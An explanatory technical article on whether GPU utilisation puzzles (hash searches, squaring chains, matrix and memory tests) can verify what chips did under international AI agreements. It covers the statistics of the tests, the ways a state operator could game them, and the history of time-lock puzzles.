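# Can GPU utilisation puzzles be gamed, and what can a verifier attest?

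## What is a utilisation puzzle, and why would a verifier want one?

A utilisation puzzle is a computing task that one party, the verifier, sends to an AI chip controlled by another party, the operator, to learn how hard the chip is working. If the right answer comes back fast enough, the verifier takes this as evidence of what the chip was doing in the meantime. The idea is part of research on AI governance, where the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models.

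### Why the operator's own figures are not enough

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. Each has data centres full of GPUs and declares that they are doing permitted work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model (inference). Satellite images can show the other side that a data centre exists, but not what it computes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, regard making credible claims about rules on computations as the central challenge for such agreements.

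The problem is easier where a cooperative third party owns the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a cloud company could probably tell a large training run from other work, and estimate how much computing it consumed, from billing records and basic technical data that the company largely holds already. This works because the customer does not control the measurements. An operator with its own data centre controls the host (the ordinary computer that the GPU plugs into), the driver software through which the host commands the GPU, and the counters that report how busy the GPU is. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a host with the right privileges can reset, forge or suppress those counters, and that even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-centre GPU, has no sealed log of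 its own use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a verifier adds up the work that the operator has declared and the verifier has checked, then compares the total with the capacity of the declared chips. If too little capacity is left over for a prohibited training run, there was no such run on those chips. This comparison is hard to make without a trustworthy meter, because a chip may be switched on and doing almost nothing. Utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip actually reaches, runs from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements such as power draw. Training software also often repeats calculations to save memory, so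 even a true count of operations overstates how much of the declared job they completed.

One of their formulas shows how much hangs on the utilisation figure:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

For illustration, suppose a developer declares a job of 10²⁶ operations, run on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The job takes about 56 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and about 69 million at 40%. An operator whose chips ran for 69 million hours may have honestly run the job at 40%, or may have run it at 50% and hidden nearly 14 million chip-hours of other work, which is about 19,000 chips running for a month.

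A verifier would therefore like a reading that does not depend on the operator's counters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already mentioned the "proof of work" used by cryptocurrency networks, a task that takes a lot of computation to solve but is easy to check. An operator who claims that its GPUs are mining cryptocurrency could show these proofs, and Scher and Thiergart hoped for something similar for AI workloads. Monfared and colleagues instead use puzzles as probes that a verifier sends in alongside the declared work.

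### The parts of a GPU that matter

A GPU has thousands of small general-purpose processors, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores. They apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. It also has tensor cores, specialised units that do little except multiply matrices (grids of numbers) very fast. The computation in AI models is largely matrix multiplication. Monfared and colleagues cite workload studies in which it makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. A test that exercises only the CUDA cores can therefore miss much of the computation that a verifier of AI training cares about.

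The chip's package also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model and its intermediate results while the GPU works on them. Two kinds of connection lead out of the package: PCIe, which links the GPU to its host and the host's slower memory, and NVLink, which links GPUs to one another. Data takes longer to arrive over PCIe than from HBM, and a verifier can try to measure that delay. An operator who wants another machine to do the work has to send it over one of these connections.

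### Nonce, task, answer, clock

All the tests follow a pattern called challenge and response. The verifier draws a nonce, a fresh random value, and builds the task around it so that answers to earlier tasks are useless. It starts its own clock and sends the task. The GPU computes and returns a short result. The verifier then checks the result, stops the clock and deducts an allowance for the network. After many rounds, it compares the average time with a limit. For example, if the GPU must sustain at least one solution every two seconds, an average above two seconds counts as a failure.

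That average is only an indirect measure of utilisation. A puzzle takes up part of the chip, and the verifier can change how much by adjusting its difficulty. Other work on the same chip competes with the puzzle and slows it down. Monfared and colleagues ran hash puzzles on a T4, a small data-centre GPU, first alone, then beside a language model that occupied about 2 GB of its memory, and then beside one that occupied about 9 GB. The answers took longer with the smaller model and longest with the larger one. A prompt answer is therefore evidence that the chip had spare capacity, and a late answer is evidence that something else was running. The verifier cannot tell from the delay alone whether that other work was permitted inference or prohibited training.

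The suite has four tests. In the hash search, the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash (a short scrambled digest that nobody can predict without computing it) falls below a target. The target sets how many attempts the search takes on average.

In the squaring chain, the GPU repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large modulus. Each step needs the previous step's result, so extra processors cannot shorten a single chain, though a GPU can run many chains in parallel.

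The matrix puzzle is a hash search in which every attempt requires a large matrix multiplication. The multiplication puts the load on the tensor cores, where AI models do most of their arithmetic.

In the memory-residency test, the verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's HBM and later, without warning, asks for a hash that depends on it. A slow answer suggests that the operator has moved the data out to make room for something else.

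Monfared and colleagues ran the three computing puzzles continuously for ten minutes alongside working language models. All three raised power consumption, and the hash and squaring puzzles noticeably slowed the models' output. The memory test, with challenges at random moments up to two minutes apart, used almost no extra power and barely slowed the models, but it took up 60 GB of memory in the H100 experiments.

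### What the verifier may already trust

How much a timing is worth depends on who could have interfered with it. Monfared and colleagues distinguish four settings:

1. The verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The operator may have modified both, or put software in between that imitates a device, and ordinary remote attestation (a signed report from the hardware about its own state) fails.
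2. The host contains a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. The verifier can rely on it to generate nonces and log replies, but the GPU remains a black box.
3. Host and GPU both run in the manufacturer's confidential-computing mode, which protects the secrecy of the work that passes between them. It does not guarantee control of the firmware or an account of the resources used.
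4. The verifier trusts the host, for instance because it resists tampering and starts only approved software, but not the GPU.

The researchers concentrate on the first setting, which is the hardest. There the verifier has to keep the clock and the source of random numbers on its own side, so every measurement includes network transit time.

They also describe the tests as only "heuristic indicators of usage, rather than full adversarial resistance or proofs". Elsewhere they make stronger claims, such as that the matrix puzzle "naturally enforces device-local execution". Their evidence supports only the weaker description, because their experiments compare loads and data placements that they arranged themselves, and they give no rates of false alarms or missed violations.

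### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When a correct answer arrives in time, it is tempting to conclude that the declared chip was busy with the puzzle and so cannot have been doing anything forbidden. That runs together four claims:

1. Some device did this work.
2. A device of this type did it.
3. This particular chip did it.
4. This chip did nothing else.

This division of the claims is an inference from what Monfared and colleagues' tests measure, and they do not set it out themselves. If a particular H100 did the work, it follows that an H100 did it and that some device did it. The reverse does not follow, because a correct hash is the same string of bits whichever machine found it. The claim that the chip did nothing else is independent of the others, since a chip can solve every puzzle and still train a model in the time left over, while a chip that is switched off all month does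 no other work but also solves no puzzles.

Different rules call for different claims. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists the problem of how a developer could show what particular chips did, namely which ones trained its model and for how long. A ban on large training runs calls for a claim about what chips did not do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) poses the problem as proving that no undeclared workloads ran on a cluster. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has the similar goal of letting an outside observer confirm that an operator runs no prohibited workloads.

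To enforce the ban, a verifier can in practice replace "this chip did nothing else" with the weaker claim that the declared chips, taken together over the whole period, did too little other work to amount to a violation. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would establish this by accounting for all of a data centre's capacity, including idle chips. The verifier also needs to establish that "this particular chip did it" for any puzzle that enters the accounts. Otherwise the verifier learns only that there was spare capacity somewhere, not that it was on a machine on the operator's list. The puzzle suite was not built to identify a particular chip. Monfared and colleagues accept in their threat model that an operator may pass a task to another GPU of the same model, so the verifier can only establish what type of device did the work.

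A solved puzzle can show that a chip did nothing else only if the puzzle is large enough to fill the chip. If the verifier knows the chip's top speed and the puzzle demands 90% of it, at most 10% remains for other work. Across 20,000 chips, that is still the computing capacity of 2,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips over multiple months. A chip that uses 90% of its capacity on puzzles also has little left for permitted work. The method would suit chips that are supposed to stand idle, but Scher and Thiergart note that turning those chips off is simpler.

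None of this works on a chip that the verifier does not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat finding hidden chips as a separate problem from monitoring known ones. They expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable first, as prohibited training comes to need fewer chips. They cite a survey of large facilities by the research group Epoch AI, which located the buildings housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

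An operator has three ways to pass a puzzle for a listed chip without the effort the verifier expects. It might use hardware faster than the verifier assumed, so that a task meant to fill the chip leaves much of it free. It might offload the task, which means sending it to a device other than the declared one. Or it might have all or much of the answer ready before it receives the puzzle.

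## What does a correct answer that arrives on time prove?

If the operator takes none of these three shortcuts, a run of correct, prompt answers gives the verifier a lower limit on how fast the chip worked on the puzzles. This limit is loose unless the verifier collects many answers, and the answers give no direct information about what else the chip was doing.

### How long a hash search takes

Each attempt in a hash search has a probability p of producing a hash below the target, so the search takes 1/p attempts on average. If the whole GPU makes R attempts per second (its hash rate), the average time is 1/(Rp) seconds. Monfared and colleagues label their main T4 experiments with a difficulty of 2¹³, or one success in 8,192 attempts, although their list of parameters gives one in 2²⁴. At a difficulty of 2¹³, a GPU that makes 8,192 attempts per second finds one solution per second on average.

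Individual search times vary widely around that average. They follow an exponential distribution with rate Rp, so the probability that a search lasts longer than t seconds is e^(−Rpt). If the average is one second, about one search in ten ends within 0.1 seconds and one in twenty lasts longer than three. The process is also memoryless, so a GPU that has searched for three seconds without success still needs another second on average. *The mathematics of Bitcoin* (2020) derives the same distribution for the time a cryptocurrency miner needs to find a block, since mining is also a hash search.

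One solve time is therefore almost useless as a measurement of R, so the verifier has to add up many. It sends a fresh nonce after each solution so that the times are independent. The sum of n times, written Sₙ, follows a Gamma distribution with shape n and rate Rp. Its mean is n/(Rp), and its standard deviation is 1/√n of the mean. Chance typically moves the total by about 22% with 20 solutions and by about 5% with 400.

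### Setting the limit

Write λ for the rate Rp at which the GPU finds solutions, and λ_min for the rate that the verifier requires. In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues give a test of the hypothesis that λ is at least λ_min. It uses the fact that 2λSₙ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, whose values anyone can look up. The verifier first chooses α, the proportion of false alarms it will tolerate when an operator runs exactly at the required rate. It then accepts the result if

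Sₙ ≤ χ²(2n, 1−α) ÷ (2λ_min) + n·t₀

Here χ²(2n, 1−α) is the value that a chi-squared variable stays below with probability 1−α, and t₀ is the time allowed per answer for network and processing delay. This allowance could also give another device time to help.

The appendix recommends an α between 1% and 10% and at least about 20 solutions. With 20 solutions, a required rate of one solution a second, an α of 5% and no delay, the chi-squared value is 55.8, so the limit is 27.9 seconds. An operator at the required rate would need 20 seconds on average. If the chip can only just reach that rate at full effort and the operator diverts 20% of the chip's capacity, the rate falls to 0.8 solutions a second and the average total rises to 25 seconds, which is still under the limit. This operator passes about 72% of the time. With 400 solutions, the limit is 433.5 seconds and the same operator needs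 500 seconds on average, so it passes about 0.3% of the time.

The formula gives these chances of passing for other cases:

| Capacity diverted | 20 solutions (limit 27.9 s) | 100 solutions (limit 117.0 s) | 400 solutions (limit 433.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 87% | 71% | 31% |
| 20% | 72% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With the recommended minimum of 20 solutions, a verifier would catch an operator who diverts half the chip but would usually miss one who diverts a fifth. To catch the latter 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, the verifier needs about 220 solutions from each chip.

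False alarms also add up. If a verifier tests 20,000 chips once a day at the 5% level, about 1,000 will fail every day even if all of them run honestly at exactly the required rate. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about verification between rival states, warns that a verifier that treats every technical fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement, but that the system deters less if operators can explain away every anomaly as a malfunction. The verifier can reduce false alarms by demanding somewhat less than the chip's full speed, but this gives a dishonest operator the same slack. It can also pool results across chips. Twenty solutions from each of 100 chips make 2,000, enough to detect a small average shortfall across the group but not to identify which chips caused it.

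The verifier can also count how many solutions arrive in a fixed period, instead of timing a fixed number of them. The count follows a Poisson distribution. For a 20-second window and the same required rate, the 5% rule is to accept 13 solutions or more, and the operator who diverts 20% passes about 81% of the time. This test does no better than timing with so little data, but an answer that never arrives automatically counts against the operator.

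### The simpler rule, and the burden of proof

For all three computing puzzles, the main text of Monfared and colleagues' paper uses the simpler test, comparing the average time with a limit of 1/λ_min. This test makes no allowance for chance variation. An honest operator running a hash search at exactly the required rate fails about 47% of the time with 20 solutions and about 49% of the time with 400. More data does not help, because the limit equals that operator's expected time. To pass 95% of the time, the operator would have to run 39% faster than required with 20 solutions, or 8% faster with 400. The test suits the squaring chain better, because the time for a fixed number of squarings varies little and a small margin of speed is enough.

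Another gap in the rule as written is that the algorithm excludes invalid answers from both the total time and the number of rounds, so the average covers only valid answers. This lets the operator influence which rounds enter the average. To prevent that, a sound test has to count a wrong or missing answer as a failure or add the elapsed time to the total.

Under both rules, the verifier also presumes that the operator complies unless the answers are slow enough to show otherwise. A pass therefore means that the verifier found too little evidence of a shortfall, and with 20 solutions it would usually find too little even if a fifth of the chip were busy elsewhere. For a pass to be strong evidence, the verifier has to presume instead that the rate is too low, and accept only total times that such a slow operator would rarely achieve. With 20 solutions and a 5% significance level, this lowers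 the limit from 27.9 seconds to 13.3, and an operator needs about 2.1 times the required rate to meet it reliably. With 400 solutions, 18% above the required rate is enough.

This reversal requires a lower confidence bound on the rate, which Monfared and colleagues give in their appendix, although they do not propose the reversal itself. For K solutions in t seconds, the bound is χ²(2K, α) ÷ (2t). A verifier who counts 400 solutions in 400 seconds can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was at least 0.92 a second. The verifier cannot derive an upper limit on the chip's speed this way, because an operator can always delay an answer.

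All these percentages hold only if the GPU works at a steady rate. In a real data centre, the amount of permitted work varies, and the puzzle rate varies with it. An α of 5% is therefore only the model's false-alarm rate. Monfared and colleagues did not quantify the real error rates, so a verifier would have to measure them on working clusters before relying on the test.

### The puzzles beside language models

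The test can reveal other work only if that work slows the puzzle down. Monfared and colleagues checked this for each computing puzzle. Their hash-puzzle runs on a T4 used two language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger model caused the longer delay. With 300 solutions per condition, chance shifts the ratio of two averages by only about 8%, so a much larger slowdown is unlikely to be an accident.

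The researchers ran the squaring chains on the same T4 under the same conditions, and added a Llama 2 model that occupied about 12 GB. Each chain was 2²⁰ (just over a million) squarings long. The text gives 256 parallel chains, but the caption of the results gives 128. The difference matters because the number of chains determines how full the chip is before the language model starts. The researchers found that solve times reacted strongly to competition for the CUDA cores, and that the pattern varied between models because some rely on those cores more than others.

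They tested the matrix puzzle on an H100, with square matrices of 32,768 rows. The times again grew with the size of the language models, which they do not name in the text. This puzzle is slow to solve. One multiplication of that size takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. If the stated difficulty of 10 is the exponent in their definition of the puzzle, a solution takes 1,024 multiplications on average, or 72 seconds on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Collecting 400 solutions would then take eight hours.

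The researchers conclude that the matrix puzzle can isolate work on the tensor cores from work on the CUDA cores, but a simpler mechanism, time-sharing, could produce much of the same slowdown. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes how NVIDIA GPUs share their time between programs. By default, programs take turns, and each has the whole chip during its turn, so a puzzle loses time to any other program, whichever cores that program uses. NVIDIA also offers a mode called Multi-Process Service, in which several programs run at once. To show that the matrix puzzle responds to the tensor cores in particular, an experiment would have to compare programs that take the same share of time but use different parts of the chip.

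The experiments also leave out the two conditions that would matter most to a treaty verifier. The language models were answering prompts, and Monfared and colleagues report no run beside a training job. They also didn't test an operator who is trying to pass. Such an operator controls the scheduling on its own machine and can give the puzzle priority, which delays the hidden work instead. The slowdowns show that the two kinds of work compete, but the operator has some choice about which one slows down. The verifier can remove that choice only by requiring a rate close to the most the chip can deliver.

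The same competition also burdens honest operators. In the ten-minute runs, the puzzles drew extra power because they kept the CUDA or tensor cores busy throughout. They also took up a significant amount of GPU memory, because the hash search uses a hash function designed to need a lot of it and the other two puzzles need working space. Monfared and colleagues warn that on a smaller GPU this could force an operator to compress the language model or move parts of it out of the GPU's memory. They suggest that the matrix puzzle could use less power than the hash search, since tensor cores are efficient, but elsewhere they describe its power overhead as consistently high. The puzzles slow permitted work for the same reason that they can detect prohibited work, so a more sensitive setting will generally burden the operator more.

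The verifier could save power by sending puzzles only occasionally. If a chip must work at full capacity on puzzles for 1% of the time, at random moments, correct answers that arrive on time show that the chip exists at those moments and that its owner can free it quickly. But the owner can resume other work as soon as each puzzle ends, so the puzzles reduce the total amount of other work by only about 1%.

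### Whose clock counts

A verifier that does not trust the device can use only times measured with its own clock. The operator could not have known the nonce before that clock started, so any work that depends on the nonce happened within the measured interval. Unless the verifier deducts an allowance for the network, that interval is at least as long as the work took, so the calculated rate is either correct or too low. Times reported by the operator don't provide this guarantee, because the operator can report any number.

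In Monfared and colleagues' main algorithm, the verifier starts and stops the timer. Their hash and squaring experiments, however, used CUDA events, which are timestamps that NVIDIA's software records on the machine under test. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where the researchers control the machine, but in a real deployment the operator controls that software. Their memory test has a similar weakness because it compares the total time with the time spent on the GPU alone, and an untrusted host could falsify the GPU time.

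Even an honest chip can be a poor witness to its own delays. Kim and colleagues note that on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs, Ada Lovelace, the chip's clock stops while another program has its turn. A puzzle that relied on this clock would miss the very delay that reveals the other program. (CUDA events do include those turns.)

Timing answers with the verifier's clock adds noise from the network, which matters less for harder puzzles. A network delay of a tenth of a second is 10% of the time for a one-second puzzle and 0.1% for a 100-second one. But 400 solutions at 100 seconds each take 11 hours, and the operator's permitted work has to run more slowly during that time.

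### From "this much was done" to "little else was done"

To move from a lower limit on the puzzle work to an upper limit on everything else, the verifier needs to know how much the chip could have done in total. Let C be the highest rate at which the chip could solve puzzles if it did nothing else, and let λ_L be the lower confidence bound on the rate it achieved. If the chip had no help, the share of its capacity left for other work was at most

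1 − λ_L/C

With 400 solutions in 400 seconds, λ_L is 0.92. If C is one solution a second, at most 8% of the chip was free. If the chip could actually solve 1.25 puzzles a second, at most 26% was free. Collecting more solutions would reduce the statistical error but would not reveal or correct this error in C.

To put an upper limit on how much other work a GPU could be doing alongside the puzzles, the verifier needs to know the fastest rate that anyone could get out of the chip, including with better software than the verifier's own. Monfared and colleagues instead advise basing λ_min on the slowest hash rate the verifier would tolerate. In one experiment, they added squaring chains until throughput stopped rising, then measured utilisation as a share of that peak. A chip at 100% is doing as many squarings as their program could achieve. A better program might do more, and the tensor cores,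 which squarings barely use, might still have room for matrix work. A verifier of AI training would therefore have to measure how much training can run beside a full load of puzzles, which no published experiment has done.

The formula also assumes that nobody else contributed to the answers. If another device supplies a fifth of the solutions, the declared chip can spend an additional fifth of its effort elsewhere, and the verifier sees no change in the rate. To exclude outside help, the verifier has to control the connections through which it could arrive. To record the traffic of a whole AI cluster, Cankaya and colleagues would place a recording device on every link between the data centre and the outside world, with taps on internal links as an optional extra layer. For puzzles, the internal links matter too, because the helper could be in the next rack. Testing all the chips in the building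 at once would address this without more taps, since a chip that helped its neighbour would fall behind on its own puzzles. Every chip inside the boundary would have to take part, including those that the operator says are idle.

Even then, the result would cover only one site. The verifier would still have to rule out hidden data centres and, as Baker and colleagues add, large scattered collections of chips.

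*notes on software based compute usage verification*, an online research note, tries to build a test that rules out other work directly. Its simplest version fills 99% of a computer's memory with random data at the start of the period and asks for the data back at the end, so anything the operator computes in between has to fit into roughly the remaining 1%. Sending that much data back and forth is impractical, so a second version starts from a short random value. The operator expands it into a large block by a deliberately slow calculation and keeps the block in memory. The verifier then sends short challenges as fast as the connection allows. Each answer combines the whole stored block with a new stream of hashes, and the verifier reports the operator if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest operator would need. Rebuilding a missing part of the block would take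 far too long, and the challenges come so close together that almost no time is left for other work.

This argument works for a computer with a single memory and a single processor. A real GPU is attached to a host with its own disk and processor. As the note's author points out, the operator could keep part of the block on the disk or let the host's processor compute part of the answer. The test is sound only if the link from the disk is too slow to bring the missing data back in time and the host's processor is too slow to be useful. By the note's rounded figures for an H100, fetching 1% of the GPU's memory from disk takes about a tenth of a second, while the GPU can read its whole memory in about a thirtieth of a second. The author thinks the first condition is achievable, but has not checked the second and calls it "fairly dicey". The author suggests replacing the calculation with a matrix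 multiplication, at which GPUs have a larger advantage.

The note carries a warning that it probably contains major errors, and nobody has yet shown that its scheme works on an H100. The scheme also proves only that a chip did nothing useful. An extension sketched in the note would let the chip carry out one permitted computation, but it relies on a form of cryptographic obfuscation with an enormous overhead.

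## Can faster hardware fake the timing of squarings?

Squaring times vary much less than hash-search times, so a verifier needs fewer measurements. But to draw a conclusion about a GPU from them, the verifier has to know how long one squaring takes on any other hardware the operator might use.

### Why more computers do not help

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed bid in an auction, so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. They needed a calculation of known length that a bigger budget could not shorten. They proposed repeated squaring rather than a search for a secret key, because a thousand computers can divide a search and finish it a thousand times sooner.

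Whoever sets the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get the modulus N. The solver receives N, a starting number g and a number of steps T, and has to find

y = g^(2^T) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Squaring g gives g², squaring that gives g⁴, then g⁸, so T squarings produce the exponent 2^T. Keeping only the remainder each time stops the numbers from growing too long to write down.

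With N = 77 (7 × 11), g = 4 and T = 10, the ten remainders are 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and 25, so the answer is 25. A second computer would not help, because it could not start on the sixth remainder until the first computer had found the fifth.

With numbers this small, the sequence repeats every four steps, and a solver who noticed could work out the final number without doing every squaring. Rivest and colleagues point out that choosing the primes and the starting number carefully guarantees that the sequence takes very long to repeat, but they expect random choices to be safe in practice.

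A chain of hashes, each computed from the one before, would also be sequential. Rivest remarks in the 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that the algebra of squaring has other useful properties. The main one is that whoever made the modulus can find the answer quickly.

### The trapdoor

Someone who knows p and q can calculate φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1). By Euler's theorem, exponents that leave the same remainder when divided by φ(N) give the same answer modulo N, provided g shares no factor with N. In the example, φ(77) is 6 × 10 = 60, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. Someone who knows the factors can therefore skip the ten squarings and compute 4⁴ = 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77.

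The shortcut saves more computation as the chain gets longer. For 2²⁰ steps and a modulus of 2,048 bits (about 600 decimal digits), it replaces about a million squarings with roughly 3,000 multiplications. A verifier who made the modulus can use it to check answers with little computation, and an operator who knew the factors could produce answers the same way.

The operator must therefore never choose the modulus or learn its factors. The verifier can't check this by inspecting the modulus afterwards, because a large number whose factors the operator knows looks the same as one whose factors it doesn't. Monfared and colleagues assume that the factors are hidden but do not specify who generates the modulus. In a treaty setting, the verifier could generate it, or several parties could generate it jointly so that none of them learns the factors. The modulus also has to be large, and the verifier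 should replace it regularly so that a well-funded operator doesn't have years to factor it.

The claim that an operator needs the factors of N to shortcut the squarings is well supported but still partly an assumption. Rivest and colleagues note that computing φ(N) is provably as hard as factoring N, but they say only that there "seems" to be no shortcut that avoids φ(N). *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring Is Equivalent to Factoring* (Lior Rotem and Gil Segev, 2020) covers methods that only add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo N. It proves that any such method needing fewer sequential steps than the chain would also yield a way to factor N, even if the method uses many processors in parallel and prepares in advance. The proof does not cover methods that exploit the digits of the numbers.

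### A proof that anyone can check

The trapdoor helps only a verifier who holds the factors. A verifiable delay function takes a set number of sequential steps to compute, but anyone can check its answer quickly without a secret. Monfared and colleagues use Benjamin Wesolowski's version, which adds a short proof to the squaring chain.

Once the operator has found y, a hash of the puzzle and the answer determines a prime number ℓ. The operator divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient k and a remainder r, and sends the proof π = g^k mod N. The verifier can find r quickly without computing the whole of 2^T. It then checks that

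π^ℓ × g^r mod N = y

The equation holds for a correct answer because (g^k)^ℓ × g^r is g^(kℓ + r), and kℓ + r is 2^T.

Suppose ℓ is 3 in the earlier example. Dividing 1,024 by 3 gives a quotient of 341 and a remainder of 1, so the proof π is 4³⁴¹ mod 77, which is 37. The verifier computes 37³ mod 77 = 64, multiplies by 4¹ to get 256, and reduces that mod 77 to get 25 again. A real system uses a far larger prime. The prime also has to depend on y, since an operator who knew ℓ beforehand could pick any π and work out a false y to match.

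The check takes about the same effort for a million steps as for a trillion. Monfared and colleagues also combine the proofs of a whole batch of chains into one equation. Their main algorithm does not quite match this, because in it the GPU returns only a single hash of all the answers. A verifier who receives only that hash has to compute the answers itself, which it can do quickly only if it knows the factors.

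Both checking methods establish that y is correct. If nobody on the operator's side knew the factors or another shortcut, some machine must have performed T squarings in sequence. The mathematics does not limit how fast a machine can perform each squaring.

### Thirty-five years of squarings in two months

Rivest and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that a fast computer was better than a slow one, although many computers were no better than one. They thought the difference in speed was manageable because consumer hardware was within "a small constant factor" of the hardware available to large intelligence organisations.

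A public test began three years later, when Rivest made a squaring puzzle, known as LCS35, for a time capsule marking the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It consisted of 79,685,186,856,218 squarings with a 2,048-bit modulus, and he meant it to last 35 years. In his 2019 talk, Rivest said he had calculated that number by starting from an estimate of 3,000 squarings per second for a Java program, then assuming that computers would become 22% faster every year until 2012 and 7.5% faster every year after that.

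Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the solution in April 2019. He used an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary desktop processor, for three and a half years, according to *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, the announcement by the laboratory's successor, MIT CSAIL. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives three years and three months. These durations imply 720,000 to 780,000 squarings per second, or 1.3 to 1.4 microseconds each. Rivest's growth rates imply about 50,000 per second for a computer of 2016, so Fabrot's was about 14 times faster than forecast.

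Software probably explains part of this error. Fabrot used GMP, a library tuned for arithmetic on very large numbers, while Rivest's starting figure came from Java code. A verifier who calibrates a time limit with its own program runs the same risk.

A team called Cryptophage finished the puzzle in May 2019 after two months, averaging about 66 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per squaring. It used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular task, and a new squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University. The mailing-list thread *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Åberg, 2019) includes a report of 70 nanoseconds, and at that speed the whole puzzle would take 65 days. The FPGA was roughly 20 times faster than Fabrot's desktop processor, although both performed the same squarings in the same order.

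The gain came from doing work in parallel within each squaring. To square a 2,048-bit number, a computer splits it into shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces by one another and adds up the products. The multiplications don't depend on each other, so a chip with enough multipliers can do them all at once. Rivest and colleagues had mentioned that a small amount of this parallel work might be possible.

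A competition that began in late 2019 produced even faster circuits, for a 1,024-bit modulus. Jane Street, a trading firm whose employee won the final round, describes two of the designs. The faster one, by Eric Pearson, took 25.2 nanoseconds per squaring. It gave each piece of the number a spare bit, so that a carry moved only to the next piece instead of rippling through the whole result. It also looked up remainders in a table prepared for the modulus, which the organisers had announced in advance. The Jane Street entry took 46 nanoseconds but used only a third of the FPGA. Its designer thought neither design's main techniques would work efficiently on a GPU or an ordinary processor.

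A 1,024-bit squaring needs only about a quarter of the multiplications of a 2,048-bit one, so these records do not show that squaring became nearly three times faster after Cryptophage. The Jane Street designer estimated that a version scaled up to LCS35 would still have taken a little over two months. Rivest has since set a replacement puzzle that should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

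An error of this size is harmless for a time capsule, but it matters more to a verifier who wants to recognise a GPU by its speed. An operator who diverts a fifth of a chip causes a 25% delay, far less than a 20-fold difference between two devices.

### What the published GPU times imply

Since a single chain would leave most of a GPU idle, Monfared and colleagues run many chains at once and time the whole batch.

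On a T4 with 256 chains, the average times were 5.216 seconds for chains of 2²⁰ steps, 10.278 seconds for 2²¹ steps and 20.359 seconds for 2²² steps. Doubling the length slightly less than doubles the time, which is consistent with a fixed overhead of 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per batch plus a time proportional to the number of steps.

In the shortest of these batches, each chain took about five microseconds per step, while Fabrot's processor needed 1.4 microseconds or less. If the moduli were of similar size, a desktop computer would have finished a single chain more than three times as fast as the T4. But the T4 worked on all 256 chains at once, so it completed 268 million squarings in 5.216 seconds, or 51 million per second.

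The table below compares this batch with the other hardware. Monfared and colleagues report no tests on an ordinary processor or an FPGA, so the times in the last three columns are calculated from the published speeds. The calculation for Fabrot's processor uses the slower of the two reported speeds and only one core, because a single chain can't make good use of several.

| Hardware | Modulus | Time per step | One chain of 2²⁰ steps | 256 such chains | Units needed to finish in 5.2 s |
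|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 GPU, 256 chains at once | not stated | 5.0 µs | – | 5.2 s | 1 |
| One core of Fabrot's processor | 2,048 bits | 1.4 µs | 1.5 s | 6.2 min | 72 |
| Cryptophage FPGA | 2,048 bits | 70 ns | 0.07 s | 18.8 s | 4 |
| Jane Street circuit (a third of an FPGA) | 1,024 bits | 46 ns | 0.05 s | 12.3 s | 3 |
| Pearson FPGA | 1,024 bits | 25.2 ns | 0.03 s | 6.8 s | 2 |

If the T4 used a 2,048-bit modulus, 72 desktop cores could have matched it. A single server processor could plausibly keep up, since some have 128 or more cores, although cores generally run more slowly when all are busy. Four of Cryptophage's FPGAs would also have been enough. For a 1,024-bit modulus, three copies of the Jane Street circuit might fit on one FPGA and would finish the batch in a little over four seconds.

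These comparisons depend heavily on the missing modulus size. Halving the length of the modulus cuts the work per squaring to about a quarter, so around 20 desktop cores might have been enough if the T4's chains used 1,024 bits, while nearly 300 could have been needed if they used 4,096. A verifier needs a comparison in which every device uses the same modulus and runs the best available program, but nobody has published one for this puzzle.

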